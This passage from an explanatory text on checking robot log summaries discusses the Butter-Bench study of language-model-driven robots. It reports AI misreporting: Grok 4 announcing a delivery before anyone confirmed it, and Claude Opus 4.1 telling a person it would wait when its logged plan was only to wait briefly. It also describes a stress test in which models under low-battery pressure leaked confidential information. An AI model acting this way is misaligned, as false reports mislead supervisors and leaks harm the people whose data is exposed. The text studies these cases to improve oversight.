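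An explicit model also determines which questions a program can answer. The review *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) sorts explanation methods by Judea Pearl's three levels of causal knowledge: seeing that two things go together, predicting what an action will do, and imagining what would have happened otherwise. A program can answer a first-level question, such as "Did the robot stop after detecting a person?", from a log. To answer a third-level question, such as "Would it have stopped without the person?", it needs a model of how the planner makes decisions, or the planner itself to rerun.

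### Checking a summary claim by claim

A reader who has both the summary and the log can check one against the other in four steps:

1. Split the summary into separate claims, including any that a word such as "for" or "so" implies.
2. Link each claim to the log entries that support it.
3. Mark every claim that has no entry behind it, or that goes further than its entries do.
4. Read the log entries that no claim used, and ask whether any of them would change the conclusion.

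The table applies the first three steps to the last line of the corridor log, "stopped for person, rerouted".

| Claim | Log entry | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stopped | 12.1 s, hold | Goes too far: the entry shows a command, not the wheels |
| A person was there | 12.0 s, person 0.62 | Goes too far: the entry shows a detection |
| The person was the reason for the stop | None | Unsupported |
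| The planner chose another route | 14.2 s, route B | Supported |
| The person was the reason for the new route | None | Unsupported, and "clear" at 14.0 s counts against it |

In the fourth step, the reader finds two unused entries, "timeout" and "clear". An omission matters if knowing about it would change what she does. An engineer who thought the stop was unnecessary would adjust the person detector if she didn't know about the timeout, but would look at the planner's time limit first if she did. The summary should therefore include the timeout. A better version would be: "Planner timed out and ordered a hold just after a possible person was detected; it chose route B after the corridor cleared. Cause of hold not logged."

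This version is much longer than four words, and a supervisor with twenty robots to watch may not want it. If there is room for only a few words, "held after planner timeout, rerouted" is safer than the original because "after" gives the order of the entries without implying a cause.

The third step would have caught the false statement about the TIAGo robot's plan, since the robot records its plan as a list of skills. The fourth step is harder because a long log may have thousands of unused lines. Searching first for warnings, timeouts, failed steps and changes of plan in the seconds before the action helps. A second language model could do much of this work, but it could overlook the same entry as the model that wrote the summary, so a person should check a sample.

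Passing the check shows only that a summary agrees with its log, which may itself misrepresent the computation.

### Which explanations people trust

Someone who finds an explanation convincing may never check it. In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) studied which kinds of explanation make people trust a robot. Their robot learned to open medicine bottles with safety caps from 64 human demonstrations, recorded with a glove that measured force. It chose each action by combining a model that had learned which sequences of steps open a bottle with another that predicted the next step from the forces on the gripper.

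Both models could supply an explanation while the robot worked. A display of the planned steps showed where the robot was in the task, and a display of the forces showed what the gripper was trying to detect. The forces matter because a viewer can't see on video whether the gripper is pressing down hard enough to release the cap. The robot could also produce a summary in words, for example that the key actions were pushing the cap three times and twisting it three times. The sequence of actions printed with that example appears to contain only two twists. Checking the summary claim by claim would find this sort of mistake.

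Edmonds and colleagues showed people a robot opening bottles, accompanied by different kinds of explanation, and asked them to rate how much they trusted it. The participants then watched new runs without explanations and predicted what the robot would do. Detailed, live displays of the robot's internal decisions raised trust more than text summaries did. The explanations people trusted most did not necessarily come from the parts of the system that contributed most to opening the bottles.

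This is a good reason to offer supervisors more than a sentence of text, but it doesn't show that text is the problem. The live displays were more detailed than the summaries and showed each detail at the moment it applied, so either difference could explain the result. A detailed running commentary in words might have done as well. More data isn't always better, since the sensor plots in the RONAR study didn't help people find failures. The bottle displays may have worked because they organised the data into steps and forces relevant to the task.

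A display also does harm if it makes people trust a faulty robot. The prediction test is therefore more relevant to a supervisor than the ratings, because someone who can predict what a robot will do next is more likely to notice when it goes wrong.

### Robots run by general language models

Developers increasingly use a general language model to direct a robot, which puts the model's own prose into the log. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) connected several commercial models to a small wheeled robot at the company Andon Labs and gave them office errands that involved delivering butter. At each step the model received information about its surroundings, reasoned about what to do, and called one tool, such as "drive", "take photo", "send message" or "dock". The best model completed 40% of the tasks, compared with 95% for people who steered the robot through a web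 page.

A log from such a robot includes tool calls, which reliably record what the model ordered, and messages to people, which may be wrong. For example, Grok 4 sent the message "Butter delivered at your location!" at 03:00:36 and called "dock" six seconds later, before anyone could have confirmed taking the butter.

A message may also differ from the model's reasoning. In one run, Claude Opus 4.1 told a man named Adam that it would return to its dock once he had taken the butter. In the text logged with its next call, to the "wait" tool, the model's stated plan was only to "wait a brief moment and then head to the dock". Sharrock and colleagues counted this run as a success because the model had said it would wait. Someone who read only the message would expect the robot to stay until Adam came.

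The operator of a commercial model may not receive its full reasoning. If the provider returns a shortened version written by other software, the operator's log contains a later summary where a reader would expect the reasoning itself, and she can't run an edit test on the original reasoning. Before relying on such text, she should check the provider's documentation to find out whether it is the full reasoning or a summary, and label it as such in the log.

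The provider has both the full reasoning and the summary, so it can measure how well they agree. The claim-by-claim check works here too, with the full reasoning in place of the log. The check should report unsupported claims and important omissions separately, because a summary with no false statements could still leave out the step where the model decided to ignore an obstacle.

### The robot that could not dock

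During early work on Butter-Bench, the robot's battery was running down and its charging dock malfunctioned. The robot, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.5, kept receiving the same instruction to redock. At first it replied with ordinary fault reports, which said that docking had timed out and that the battery was at 19% and not charging, and recommended that someone check the dock.

After about twenty more attempts, the replies had become very strange. One, headed "Existential Crisis #22", read "If a robot docks in an empty room, does it make a sound?" The replies also included a claim that the system had "achieved consciousness and chosen chaos", a mock therapy session for a robot with "docking anxiety", and a musical about failing to dock, to the tune of "Memory" from *Cats*.

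Sharrock and colleagues call this "a complete meltdown" and refer to the text as the model's "internal thoughts". They write that it concerned them at first, but they don't claim that the model felt anything. The excerpts they print are labelled as the assistant's replies to the instruction, so they may not be private reasoning. The researchers could not reproduce the behaviour in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt to charge, but wrote nothing as dramatic.

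There are at least three ways to read these replies. The model may have been in some state that worked like distress, which the text expressed. It may have been playing the broken robot familiar from films. Or it may simply have been continuing a pattern, since a language model predicts what comes next from the text so far. After twenty failures and a series of increasingly odd replies, an even odder one is likely. The last two explanations can both be true, because films about robots are part of what the model learned to continue.

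We think the evidence favours role-play and continuation. The replies are numbered like instalments and full of jokes, and one quotes the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Similar text can also appear when nothing is wrong. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to "pass the butter", it replied "What is my purpose?", a line from a butter-passing robot in the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, and then explained that it was not that robot. The failure to reproduce the behaviour in newer models is less informative, because their developers may have trained them to write more soberly, which would change the text whatever caused the original behaviour.

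Experiments could settle the question, but reading the replies further won't. For each interpretation, the table gives a change to make and the result that would support that interpretation.

| Reading | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation | Replace the earlier dramatic replies with plain ones, keeping every failure and battery reading | The next reply is plain |
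| Role-play | Keep the failures, but describe them as faults in a printer instead of a robot | The talk of consciousness and existential crisis disappears |
| Distress | Require plain replies throughout, and vary only whether the robot can charge | The model does worse at tasks unrelated to charging, although its text stays plain |

Each comparison needs many runs. The last test also needs a control for distraction, because repeated error messages could make a model worse at other tasks without anything like distress. One such control would replace the charging failures with equally frequent errors from something unimportant, such as a broken status light.

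Sharrock and colleagues later ran an experiment that came close to this test. They let models believe that the battery was low and the charger broken, then offered a repair in exchange for confidential information. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of a laptop screen, though the researchers think it may not have understood that the document was confidential. GPT-5 would not send a picture but told them where to find the open laptop. The researchers don't describe making the same requests to a robot with a full battery, so the results don't show whether the threat of running out of power made a difference.

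Someone with access to the model's weights could also train a probe to detect distress-like activity. She would have to test it on cases where the model writes comic despair for a fictional character. If the probe responds just as strongly there, it can't distinguish distress from role-play. If it responds only to the real charging failure, and changing the activity it detects changes the model's choices, the distress interpretation becomes more credible, though this still wouldn't settle whether the model feels anything.

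An engineer who only needs to repair the robot can ignore most of this. Even the strangest replies repeat the same readings: 19% battery, 14.11 volts, not charging, docking timeout. They also contain invented faults worded like real ones, including "memory leak detected" and "total system failure". A program that searches logs for such phrases could raise a false alarm, and a summary program could report a memory fault that never happened. To prevent this, the software should store the model's prose separately from the readings and error codes from the robot itself.
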